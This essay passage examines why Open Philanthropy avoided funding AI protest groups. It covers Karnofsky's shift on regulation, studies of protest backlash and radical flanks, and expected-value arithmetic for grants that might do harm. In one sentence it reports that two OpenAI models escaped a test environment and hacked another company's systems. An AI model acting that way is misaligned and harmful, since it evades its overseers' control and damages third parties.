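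A harder test of this fear came in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, the charity whose lobbying arm later co-sponsored SB 1047, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. For a few months, newspapers regularly covered the risk of extinction on their front pages and legislators asked about it in parliament.

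Governments did respond. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained the largest models and to share their safety test results. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, but legislators added duties for makers of general-purpose models in 2023. After its governor vetoed SB 1047, California adopted a narrower law in 2025 requiring the biggest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

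Publicity probably brought some of this regulation forward, as Karnofsky had predicted, though it is hard to say how much, because ChatGPT's success would have put AI on the political agenda anyway. But the rules were milder than he had feared. Most require companies to disclose information or test their products, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. No government imposed the six-month pause. Critics of the European law say it burdens companies for little benefit. If they are right, it could count as the kind of regulation Karnofsky had in mind.

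By 2026 many people inside the industry had the opposite worry. *Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress. Vice President JD Vance described the companies as pleading for rules, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Regulation could still be badly designed, but it is hard to argue that the main danger is regulating too soon.

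### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky gave up part of the 2016 argument. In *We're Not Ready*, an October 2023 essay about whether the world should pause AI development, he wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a global pause on making general AI systems more capable, on building more of the specialised chips used to train them, and on the most relevant improvements in algorithms. He added, "I didn't have this view a few years ago."

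His opinion of regulation changed as AI systems changed. By 2023 he found it hard to rule out that a slightly larger model, or a better way of using an existing one, could cause a catastrophe. Companies could not yet protect their models from theft, and a stolen model might become more dangerous later as people found ways to improve it. Researchers could also learn a lot about safety by studying the models they already had. He now considered regulation necessary, and thought it should almost certainly be stricter than the limits companies set for themselves.

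The claim that regulation would do harm because AI posed few risks was reasonable in 2016, but Karnofsky had abandoned it by late 2023. PauseAI began that year, so by the time there was a protest group to fund, he no longer believed one of the main premises of the original argument. He was writing for himself and not for Open Philanthropy, so his colleagues may have disagreed. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

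He still feared bad regulation, but he now worried that it would be incomplete or easy to ignore. Campaigners who asked for a full pause might get a partial one. If only some countries stopped, researchers could move to the others. If a government banned large training runs for a while but allowed better algorithms and more chips, progress might be extremely fast once the ban ended, especially if the public had decided that the campaigners "cried wolf". And if the rules were so loose that companies could ignore them, cautious people would drop out of AI development and leave it to the reckless.

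For example, he thought it would probably be good for an American law to ban training runs above the size of the best existing models until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks, even if other countries had not yet joined in and enforcement was weak at first. He thought a poorly enforced pause by executive order, likely to disappear when the other party took power, would be bad. He was not confident about either judgement.

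The good example included "broad but not necessarily overwhelming support from the general public". In 2016 Karnofsky treated public attention mainly as a source of bad regulation, but by 2023 he described public support as part of the background to a good law. A law that voters care about is harder to repeal than an order that only experts have noticed, which is an argument for at least some mass advocacy. In a footnote, Karnofsky wrote that although he wasn't sure he should campaign for a particular policy himself, "at least someone should be trying it", partly to learn how feasible it is to mobilise the public.

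He was instead promoting responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises to pause if its models become dangerous faster than its protections improve. He thought that people who disagreed about the size of the risks could all support a conditional promise, but that few of them would join a coalition for an immediate pause. One reader replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a pause, and that moral stigma could hold back the industry without any new law. Another doubted that the public would support halting chip production once it began to eliminate jobs and hurt the stock market. Nobody had yet run a campaign large enough to settle the question.

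In 2016, Karnofsky complained of a shortage of projects ready for funding. He later went to work for Anthropic, and in an interview while he was there, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he described a field full of useful and concrete projects, where people had once spent much of their time trying to convince others to care. If he is right that the shortage is over, a funder could think that publicity does no harm and still prefer to spend its money on something else.

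### How the researchers reacted

The 2016 argument rested on the assumption that AI researchers would mostly be the ones hearing warnings about AI. In 2023, some of the most eminent AI researchers were giving those warnings, whereas cryonics never had supporters of that standing in cryobiology. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, both signed that year's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

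Some researchers did turn against the subject when regulation was at stake. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Andrew Ng, another leading machine learning researcher, publicly rejected the extinction argument and opposed SB 1047, which Hinton and Bengio supported. To that extent the prediction came true. But LeCun had been dismissive for years before there was any bill to oppose, so publicity can't have been the original cause of his scepticism. The profession also split, which is a much milder outcome than uniting in opposition, because a funder who annoyed half the field could still find plenty of advisers in the other half.

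The 2026 letter is stronger evidence of a change. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief executive and several co-founders of Anthropic. In the cryonics story, by contrast, the established scientists tried to drive the outside advocates out of business.

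The letter is a limited measure of opinion. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passed on a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, or around 4 percent across the three. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the letter. Mowshowitz also noted that the wording let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks.

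Even some of the letter's signatories had doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools of governance would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately controlling the pace of AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Others went much further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

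The signatories seem to have become alarmed largely because of their own work, not because of anyone's campaign. Many wrote about how fast the models they worked on were improving, and a week before the letter, as Gold reported, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company's systems. We therefore can't infer from the letter that researchers would have tolerated a noisy campaign in 2016, when the systems were far weaker. Karnofsky's fear about them was reasonable then, but it is much harder to defend now that the subject has so many supporters inside the companies.

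Caution also had drawbacks. The essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that people worried about AI talk about it too timidly, given how many Nobel laureates, lab heads and highly cited researchers share their concern. The writer recalls a dinner with an elected official where the other guests were encouraged to speak their minds, but the boldest thing they said was that future AI systems might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. One dinner is weak evidence, but it illustrates how people who fear sounding extreme can leave a politician thinking the danger is smaller than they believe it is.

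None of this settles how researchers would respond to protest itself. An engineer who signs a letter about pacing AI may still resent a crowd outside the office, and may resent it more if somebody has chained the doors shut. Social scientists have directly tested whether such disruption turns people against a cause, mostly with other movements.

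## What studies of protest say about backlash

People who warn that protest will backfire can mean at least four things. The public may dislike the protesters, turn against their cause, or think less of moderate groups working on the same problem, and voters and legislators may move in the opposite direction. A single protest can have some of these effects and not others. Open Philanthropy had most reason to worry about harm to the moderate groups, because it had spent years building them up. A protest group that only made itself unpopular would waste one grant, but one that made officials suspicious of every think tank that mentions AI catastrophe could undo much of what the funder's other grants had achieved.

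### Opinion of the protesters

Disruptive protesters usually make themselves unpopular. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. The experiments covered protests for animal rights, against Donald Trump and against abortion, among other causes. Participants supported a movement less when its activists did something extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. They tended to see these actions as immoral, felt less connection to the activists and so identified less with the movement.

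James Ozden objected that *Feinberg et al., 2020* made sure every participant heard about a protest, whether mild or extreme. In real life, most people never hear about a quiet march. An extreme action may win less support per viewer, but it usually has far more viewers. Ozden works at Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements and is fairly optimistic about them.

Coverage of Just Stop Oil supports his point about attention. The small British group blocked roads and interrupted sports events to demand that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, counted its mentions in the British press over three years. In April 2023 another climate group, Extinction Rebellion, held a lawful march in London that was at least a hundred times the size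 of Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil got more coverage that month. Much of the coverage was abusive. The Daily Mail used "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles on the group between March 2023 and March 2025. Only 16 percent of the public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil.

### Support for the cause

Researchers disagree about whether disliking protesters makes people less supportive of their cause. Feinberg and his colleagues found that it did in five of their six experiments. But Colin Davis, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wrote in The Week's *Just Stop Oil* that making people like protesters less in his experiments did not change their support for the protesters' demands. He said he had repeated the result with British, American and Polish participants and with several causes, but had not yet published it.

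Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reported a similar finding by Nylund and colleagues, who showed descriptions of climate protests to 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults. Extreme tactics could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider movement or for climate action. With samples that small, they could easily have missed a modest effect. A preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, reports the opposite result.

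Peaceful protest does better at winning support. *Do protests work* (Dickens 2025), a review of the research, cites a meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of 16 studies, most of them experiments. People who read news articles about nonviolent protests became more likely to support the cause. The published studies showed larger effects than the unpublished ones, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

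Polls during Just Stop Oil's campaign showed no general turn against climate action, and the share of British people worried about climate change stayed high. But support for the group's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences, did change. In May 2023 more people supported a ban than opposed one, by July more opposed it, and by February 2025 supporters outnumbered opponents again. Berglund and colleagues mostly attribute the fall in support to the Conservative government, which was arguing at the time that Britain needed its own oil and gas. Conservative voters' opinions changed the most, and few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted.

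This explanation is plausible, but the protests still gave ministers an unpopular opponent to campaign against, even if they didn't change anyone's mind directly. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and the government cited the group when it justified new licences.

### Support for moderate groups

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its "radical flank". It might discredit moderates by association or make them look reasonable by comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

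Each participant read about one activist group, whose tactics and aims varied, and then read the same description of a moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either marched peacefully or did things like blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

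The radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them, but support for the moderate group rose slightly. Its average score went from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, and from 5.01 to 5.25, on a shorter scale, in the animal rights one. Participants' views on the wider issues did not change. The researchers warned that their design may have favoured this result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made the contrast vivid. If they had heard about the groups months apart, they might have lumped them together. Opponents of real movements also work hard to make people see moderate and radical groups as the same.

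Simpson and colleagues varied the first group's demands separately from its tactics, which makes their experiments unusually relevant to PauseAI, a group with a drastic demand and lawful methods. In the animal rights experiment, a group that wanted to end all human use of animals for food scored 2.53 for support, against 4.46 for one that wanted better farm conditions. The drastic demand reduced support for the group about twice as much as radical tactics did. But it had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. If people respond to AI advocacy the same way, PauseAI's call for a global halt would make PauseAI less popular without reducing support for a think tank that wants safety testing.

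Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. For a week in November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists stopped traffic by climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Social Change Lab, which commissioned the survey, reported that the share who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a mainstream environmental group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent.

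Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this rise as evidence for the radical flank effect. The fund has given money to many disruptive climate groups, so it has an interest in the answer. Social Change Lab accepted that the overall rise might be explained by news of COP27, that year's United Nations climate summit, which began the day before the protests and ran for nearly two weeks. Social Change Lab's better evidence is that the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth. This is only a weak correlation, and people who followed climate news closely that fortnight may have become both more aware of the protesters and fonder of Friends of the Earth.

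The people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. Social Change Lab also found faint signs of polarisation, with people who already disliked the environmental movement becoming slightly more hostile to climate policy. A reader of *Protest movements*, the organisation's summary of its research, argued that such before-and-after surveys can mislead because respondents may give the answers they think the pollster wants.

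Other experiments on radical flanks found roughly similar results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, tested reactions to a protest about catering at a British university (485 people) and to an American campaign against fracking (455 people). In the British experiment, the presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. In the American one, the main change was a fall in support for the radicals. *They're going too far*, a preprint on an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, reports that moderate climate activists gained support when they publicly distanced themselves from radicals, which a think tank worried about Stop AI could do without spending money.

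So there is little evidence that radicals reduce support for moderates, at least among the general public. But the gains for moderates are too small to justify funding a radical group for that reason alone.

### Votes and laws

Protests tend to happen where people already support the cause, which makes their effect on votes hard to measure. Several researchers have used the weather to get around this problem. Rain keeps some people home from a protest, and it falls on supportive and unsupportive places alike. If places that had unexpectedly bad weather later vote differently from places that stayed dry, the protests are a likely reason.

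In *Do Political Protests Matter* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. They found that where the weather was good, the movement grew stronger and more people voted Republican in the 2010 elections for Congress. They also found that members of Congress responded to large rallies in their districts by voting more conservatively. As a check, they ran the same analysis with the rainfall on 627 other dates, and hardly any of those dates showed as large an effect.

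Dickens reviewed this paper and four others that used the weather similarly. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work. The table shows one main result from each paper, as the difference between places with good and bad weather.

| Protest | What changed | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican votes as a share of the population | +1.0 points | Neighbouring counties share weather, so the result may look more certain than it is |
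| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates | +2.5 points | Rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a more complicated mix of weather measures |
| First Earth Day, 1970 | Favourable attitudes to the environment years later | +0.9 points | Could be chance, though the effect on young people was clearer |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 points | Rain a month before the protests seemed to matter almost as much |
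| Violent protests, 1968 | Democratic vote share among white people | −5.6 points | A period of exceptional racial tension |

Dickens left out the Black Lives Matter result because rain that fell before the protests can't have kept anyone away from them. He combined the other three peaceful protests and got an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points, using environmental attitudes as a stand-in for votes for Earth Day. He then supposed that for every published study there was an unpublished one that found no effect, which halved the estimate and left it barely distinguishable from zero. He still put the chance that protests work in some contexts at 90 percent. That seems a little high for a handful of American studies, but the results for peaceful protest do tend to support his conclusion.

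The best evidence of political backlash comes from violent protests. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968 set off violent protests in many places, and Wasow used rainfall as a natural experiment to separate their effect from other differences between counties, a method he explained in Science News' *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*. He estimated that the violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in presidential elections, but this estimate did not use rainfall and could reflect changes that were already under way.

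The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying this result to the present, because the riots of the 1960s were much more destructive than recent ones. The result applies even less to a few dozen people holding placards outside an AI company.

Just Stop Oil had mixed results with the law. It announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests because the government had adopted its demand on new oil and gas licences. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether the parties would have taken different positions without the group. Politicians also cited its tactics when they gave the police and courts more power over protesters, and in 2024 judges sent five of its activists to prison for four to five years. In one survey about disruptive protest in general, only 29 percent of people favoured prison, but in another about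 the sentences of Just Stop Oil activists, a majority approved.

### Applying the research to AI

The experiments on extreme tactics apply more to Stop AI, whose members have blocked doors, than to PauseAI. In most of them, participants preferred the mild alternative, which was a lawful demonstration like PauseAI's. A funder who wanted to avoid a backlash could have supported PauseAI on condition that it stay within the law.

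The good results for peaceful protest don't transfer easily to PauseAI either. Dickens points out that the protests in the weather studies were all large, nationwide and American, and that their demands can't have been far outside what people considered politically acceptable. PauseAI is small and wants something drastic. Just Stop Oil got publicity despite its size, but only by using tactics that make activists unpopular. A small group that obeys the law may avoid a backlash mainly because few people notice it. That lack of attention would be a reason not to fund PauseAI, separate from the fear that publicity does harm.

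AI is also a technical subject, so protesters may struggle to explain what they want. When Berglund and colleagues asked 250 people about Just Stop Oil, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 of the 250 could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The others didn't specify that it opposed new fossil fuel production rather than all use of fossil fuels. The group's name probably added to the confusion. PauseAI's name does describe its demand, but not which AI systems it wants to pause or for how long.

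American polls have regularly found more people concerned than excited about AI. This limits what a campaign can gain by increasing agreement, just as Just Stop Oil could hardly make the British much more worried about the climate. A campaign may have more room to increase salience, or how much the issue matters to people compared with others. Someone who tells a pollster that AI development should slow down may never think about it again, and a legislator can safely ignore that person.

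Protest seems better at drawing attention to an issue than at changing opinions. News coverage of oil and gas licences rose along with coverage of Just Stop Oil. Wasow cites a more dramatic example from polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The share choosing civil rights rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent by the middle of 1963, a year of huge civil rights demonstrations, then fell almost as quickly. An AI campaign would need to have a bill ready when attention peaked.

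Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, believes that lack of awareness is the main obstacle in AI. He started a campaign at the advocacy group ControlAI to persuade governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his view, most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction, and AI policy organisations worry too much about looking respectable. He draws on his experience as a campaigner rather than on polling. If he is right, publicity is more useful than one would expect from an opinion survey.

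Drawing attention to an issue helps most when someone in power is willing to act on it. Berglund and colleagues cite research showing that protests by American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements rarely changed policy without favourable public opinion and political allies. Labour already opposed new oil licences, and the Tea Party's supporters could vote Republican, but no major party supported PauseAI.

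Open Philanthropy's grantees spend much of their time with officials, who may be a more important audience for them than the public. Trevor Levin argued in *tlevin's shortform* that radical proposals can discredit everyone associated with them, because busy policymakers rely on quick signals of credibility. He often heard people mention "bombing datacenters" as proof that those worried about AI were extreme or politically clumsy. The phrase comes from a 2023 Time magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Levin said he didn't know of much systematic evidence on either side, and asked readers for studies.

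One of them replied that he had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. He said they complained about people who were uninformed, rude or ignorant of how the political process works, and none complained about radical ideas. But policymakers who find an idea absurd may never agree to a meeting. Nearly all the experiments on protest measure public opinion, so they can't settle this disagreement. Levin's example also came from a magazine article, not a demonstration, so refusing to fund protesters would not have prevented it.

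The research can't have been the original reason for Open Philanthropy's caution. Only one of the main studies of backlash, the Tea Party paper, existed when Karnofsky gave his warning in 2016, and its results were encouraging for protesters. Later studies could have strengthened the staff's doubts about groups that break the law, but they give much less reason to avoid lawful ones. A grantmaker convinced that PauseAI's rallies would win people over would still have had to decide whether a pause was the right demand.

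## Uncertainty about what to demand, and control over the message

A campaign can achieve its goals and still make the world worse. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 post on AI governance grants, Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether achieving a goal would be good or bad on balance. He gave two examples. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or it might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI progress might calm politics by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe.

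Open Philanthropy stated this reason itself and explained it more fully than any other. It applies to policy goals in general, so it is as much a reason to hesitate over funding lobbying as over funding protests.

### The arithmetic of a grant that might do harm

Muehlhauser used a footnote to explain why a risk of harm is much worse than a risk of failure. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing. Its expected value (the average result if a funder could make the same bet many times) is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. Now suppose the chance of benefit stays the same, but the grant has a 40 percent chance of doing nothing and a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units and the cost doubles to $50,000 a unit, even though the grant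 is still twice as likely to do good as harm.

If the chance of success in this example stays at 40 percent and the chance of harm is *h*, the expected value is 40 − 100*h*.

| Chance of harm (*h*) | Expected value of $1 million | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 0.05 | 35 units | about $28,600 |
| 0.1 | 30 units | about $33,300 |
| 0.2 | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 0.3 | 10 units | $100,000 |
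| 0.4 | 0 | no benefit at any price |

The grant becomes worthless at *h* = 0.4, when harm is as likely as success. But a funder that can buy units elsewhere for $30,000 each needs at least 33.3 units for its $1 million, so it should turn this grant down once *h* passes about 0.07, even though success is still six times as likely as harm at that point.

Open Philanthropy's traditional rule of thumb was that a dollar should do about 100 times as much good as it would in the hands of a typical American, though Muehlhauser said his colleagues were still working out what threshold to use for causes like AI. The result also depends on how bad the harm would be. If the harm were twice as large as the benefit, the expected value would reach zero at *h* = 0.2.

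Better campaigning doesn't solve this problem. Let *q* be the chance that a campaign gets what it wants and *p* the chance that getting it turns out to be good. If a good result gains 100 units and a bad one loses 100, the campaign's expected value is 100*q*(2*p* − 1). Muehlhauser's second grant has *q* = 0.6 and *p* = 2/3, which again comes to 20 units. Good organisers can raise *q*, but if *p* is one half, the expected value is zero whatever *q* is. If *p* is below one half, raising *q* increases the expected harm. Research on whether protests work is mostly about *q*.

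Modest disagreements about *p* have large effects. A campaigner who is 90 percent sure that a pause would be good should value a campaign for it at 80*q*, while a grantmaker who is 60 percent sure but agrees on everything else should value it at 20*q*, a quarter as much. A critic of Open Philanthropy who posts as Akash suspected that he and its staff differed in roughly this way. He thought the staff saw many ways that AI could turn out and wanted clever people to think about them. He put more weight on superhuman AI arriving while the world was unprepared, and wanted people to understand the danger of racing towards it.

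Other funders have faced the same problem. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest individual donors to AI safety, has said that sign uncertainty often comes up in grant discussions at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving. But nobody can measure *h* or *p* for an AI policy, and a grantmaker who dislikes campaigners can always imagine some way for their demand to backfire. A funder can use the arithmetic to work out what follows from its doubts, but not to check whether they are reasonable.

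### Paying for people and knowledge

Open Philanthropy responded by funding work that seemed likely to help regardless of which policies proved right. In 2016, Karnofsky had already said he preferred work that "seems robustly likely to be useful", and one of his main goals was to get more people thinking about the risks, especially people with technical training. A movement that has recruited thousands of people to demand a pause would find it much harder than an analyst to change its position when the evidence changes.

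Research was also attractive because it might reveal which goals were good. Suppose a study could show in advance whether the campaign in Muehlhauser's second example would do harm. The funder would cancel the campaign in the 20 percent of cases where it would, so on average it would spend $800,000 on campaigning and gain 40 units. Even if the study cost $1.2 million, the total of $2 million would buy those units at $50,000 each, the same price as going ahead without the study. The funder could therefore sensibly spend more on the study than on the campaign itself.

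Muehlhauser followed the same reasoning in late 2024, when he said that most of the AI funding had gone to talent and basic knowledge rather than advocacy for specific interventions. His reasons included uncertainty about when the worst might happen, and about whether to worry more about AI escaping human control or a few people using it to seize power. He didn't use the phrase "sign uncertainty", so the link between the two statements is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

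By then, his uncertainty had narrowed to which rules to have. He wrote in the same post that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate and that they needed substantial regulation.

He also said that his grantees often advocated different policies, and sometimes nearly opposite ones. That is a reasonable approach for a funder that doesn't trust its own judgement and hopes that debate will expose the bad ideas. But it weakens the case for leaving out PauseAI, because a funder that pays for both sides of an argument doesn't need to be sure that a pause is right before funding a group that argues for one. Open Philanthropy could still have preferred groups that were more open to changing their proposals than PauseAI, which is named after its demand.

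### Harm from research and from waiting

Research carries sign uncertainty too. Muehlhauser acknowledged in 2020 that grants for technical safety work had some, though he met it more often in governance. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), he warned that government funding for poorly specified safety research could widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what people know about making them safe. Methods that make a system more reliable can also make it more profitable. Field-building has a similar weakness, since a talented graduate who becomes interested in AI through a fellowship may end up building it.

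Open Philanthropy lists a 2017 grant to OpenAI among its governance grants. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and set off the commercial race that many safety advocates now want to stop. The grant may not have made much difference to that, but it shows that a funder can avoid protest and still be unsure whether it has helped.

The usual argument for funding research over advocacy is that a bad research grant only wastes effort, while bad advocacy can do damage, for instance by turning AI into a partisan issue. But a policy paper that nobody reads is harmless but also useless. One campaigner for more lobbying counted at least three researchers for every advocate in AI governance, and complained that many ideas were "orphaned" because nobody was presenting them to the people who could adopt them.

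Waiting also reduces the value of research. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the campaign could still achieve anything by the time the study in the earlier example is finished. The expected gain would fall from 40 units to 20, and the study could cost at most $600,000, rather than $1.2 million, without raising the cost per unit. Even an excellent study may not be worth funding if the time to act is running out quickly.

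The research seems to have reduced some of the uncertainty. In 2020 Muehlhauser had no list of policy goals because his team's expectations were "still in a great deal of flux". By April 2023 he had twelve goals, although he said only that much had changed in the meantime and did not credit any particular research. He did credit recent analyses with changing his mind about American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. A year earlier he had weakly favoured them, but he now thought they would probably do more harm than good, partly because they might bring powerful AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind back.

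He had reversed his view of a major government policy within a year, which is good evidence that the doubts were sincere. It also suggests that a funder who waits for research to settle the matter could wait a very long time. He still thought that none of his twelve ideas had received enough scrutiny.

### Demands that are harder to get wrong

The twelve ideas appeared less than a month after the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Muehlhauser presented them as his own tentative opinions, not Open Philanthropy's. He would require developers to get a licence before building the most capable models and to have those models independently tested. He also wanted companies to report certain accidents and near misses, as airlines do, and large computing centres to have a way to cut the power quickly in an emergency. He invited readers with useful skills, contacts or money to sign up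 if they wanted to develop or advocate for the ideas.

So from the spring of 2023, the person who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance work had a list of demands that he thought would probably help. Uncertainty about whether a demand would help or harm was still a reason to choose a campaign's demands carefully, but no longer a good reason to avoid campaigns altogether.

Uncertainty about what to demand remained a reason to hesitate over PauseAI. Muehlhauser thought some rules that merely slowed AI might be worth having, but he had not prioritized studying them. He considered it more important to be able to slow progress later, during the most dangerous period, than to slow it immediately. Several of his ideas would help with this. A government that tracks advanced chips, for example, is much better able to enforce a halt, but PauseAI wanted the halt to come before such measures.

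Other writers have since developed the case for preparing. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should "prepare to regulate" by building strong institutions with flexible powers and access to information, and that this would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies. Fist and Khan wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in response to the 2026 open letter from AI company employees. They were unsure how much automated research would accelerate AI or how dangerous that would be, but they thought some preparation was justified. Both work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that the funder supported early on, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

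A low-regret policy is one that people would not much mind having adopted if the danger turned out to be small, so it has a low *h* in the terms of Muehlhauser's footnote. But it may also have a smaller benefit. A reform that can do no harm but has only a 40 percent chance of producing 50 units of benefit is worth 20 units, which is no better than the bolder campaign with a 20 percent chance of harm. Few demands are entirely safe, either. Muehlhauser described all twelve of his ideas as complicated mixtures of pros and cons, and noted that a cyberattack could interfere with remote shutdown of chips.

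A protest group could adopt a demand of this kind. Incident reporting seems unlikely to draw many protesters, and officials might adopt it without protests, so a funder who wanted it would probably do better to pay a think tank. The capacity to pause is easier to explain to the public. The AI company employees who signed the 2026 letter asked for something close to it, and it would not commit anyone to pausing now.

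A campaign may also achieve something different from what it demands. After the 2023 pause letter, for example, governments adopted milder rules but no pause. A funder who opposed an immediate halt but wanted compulsory testing might therefore support PauseAI in the hope of a compromise. But Karnofsky warned later in 2023 that legislators could compromise on the wrong thing, such as a weak pause that leaves the most reckless developers free to carry on. So *p* should be the chance that a campaign's actual results are good, which is harder to estimate than the chance that its demand is good.

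### What the public hears

Even a funder who is sure of the demand may worry about how campaigners will express it. A think tank can check a report line by line before publishing it, but anyone can bring a sign to a demonstration, and reporters decide which signs to photograph. Open Philanthropy never published an argument against protest on these grounds, but some of its staff made remarks that suggest one.

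The earliest worry is Karnofsky's, from 2016, that people paid to discuss the misuse of AI would seek attention for it. They could do so without being dishonest, because a group that depends on donors has to show results, and the size of an audience is easier to measure than how much it understood. Surveys could measure what people had learned, but a funder would have to pay for them and a small group would struggle to run them well.

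Public messages are also hard to take back. Researchers who find a mistake in a paper can publish a correction that many of the specialists who relied on the paper will see, but most people who remember a slogan will never see it corrected. Trevor Levin complained that people kept bringing up "bombing datacenters", an example of a message that persisted despite any attempts to explain it.

Levin's opinion is particularly relevant because he had worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy since June 2023, according to *Trevor Levin*, his staff profile on The Org. Writing as tlevin, he suggested that AI safety advocates pay too much attention to the "Overton window", the range of ideas people consider acceptable, which a radical proposal is supposed to widen. He thought they should pay more attention to ratchets, small reforms that are hard to reverse once they pass and that make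 the next step look less drastic. One critic replied that companies and their allies routinely describe ordinary regulation as radical to defeat it, and that the boldest public statements about AI risk, including the pause letter, had done a lot of good. Levin was giving a personal view and did not connect it to any grant.

If Open Philanthropy wanted control over messages, it did not always insist on it. It could have read the script of a cartoon about AI before paying for the animation, but it also funded training for journalists, who answer to their editors. General support gives a funder even less control. The Future of Life Institute received its last listed grant from Open Philanthropy in 2018 and published the pause letter five years later.

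Cautious wording also has risks. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* objects to campaigning for AI rules without mentioning the risk of extinction, in the hope of slowing AI a little or building something useful for later. The writer believes that some ways of slowing AI make it harder to persuade policymakers to adopt the rules that would prevent a catastrophe, and that too few advocates treat politicians and voters as adults. On this view, a respectable group that campaigns about job losses or biased algorithms could do more damage than one that states its fears bluntly. A funder worried about the message would then have a reason to prefer PauseAI, which is open about its fear of extinction.

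### Who should talk to politicians

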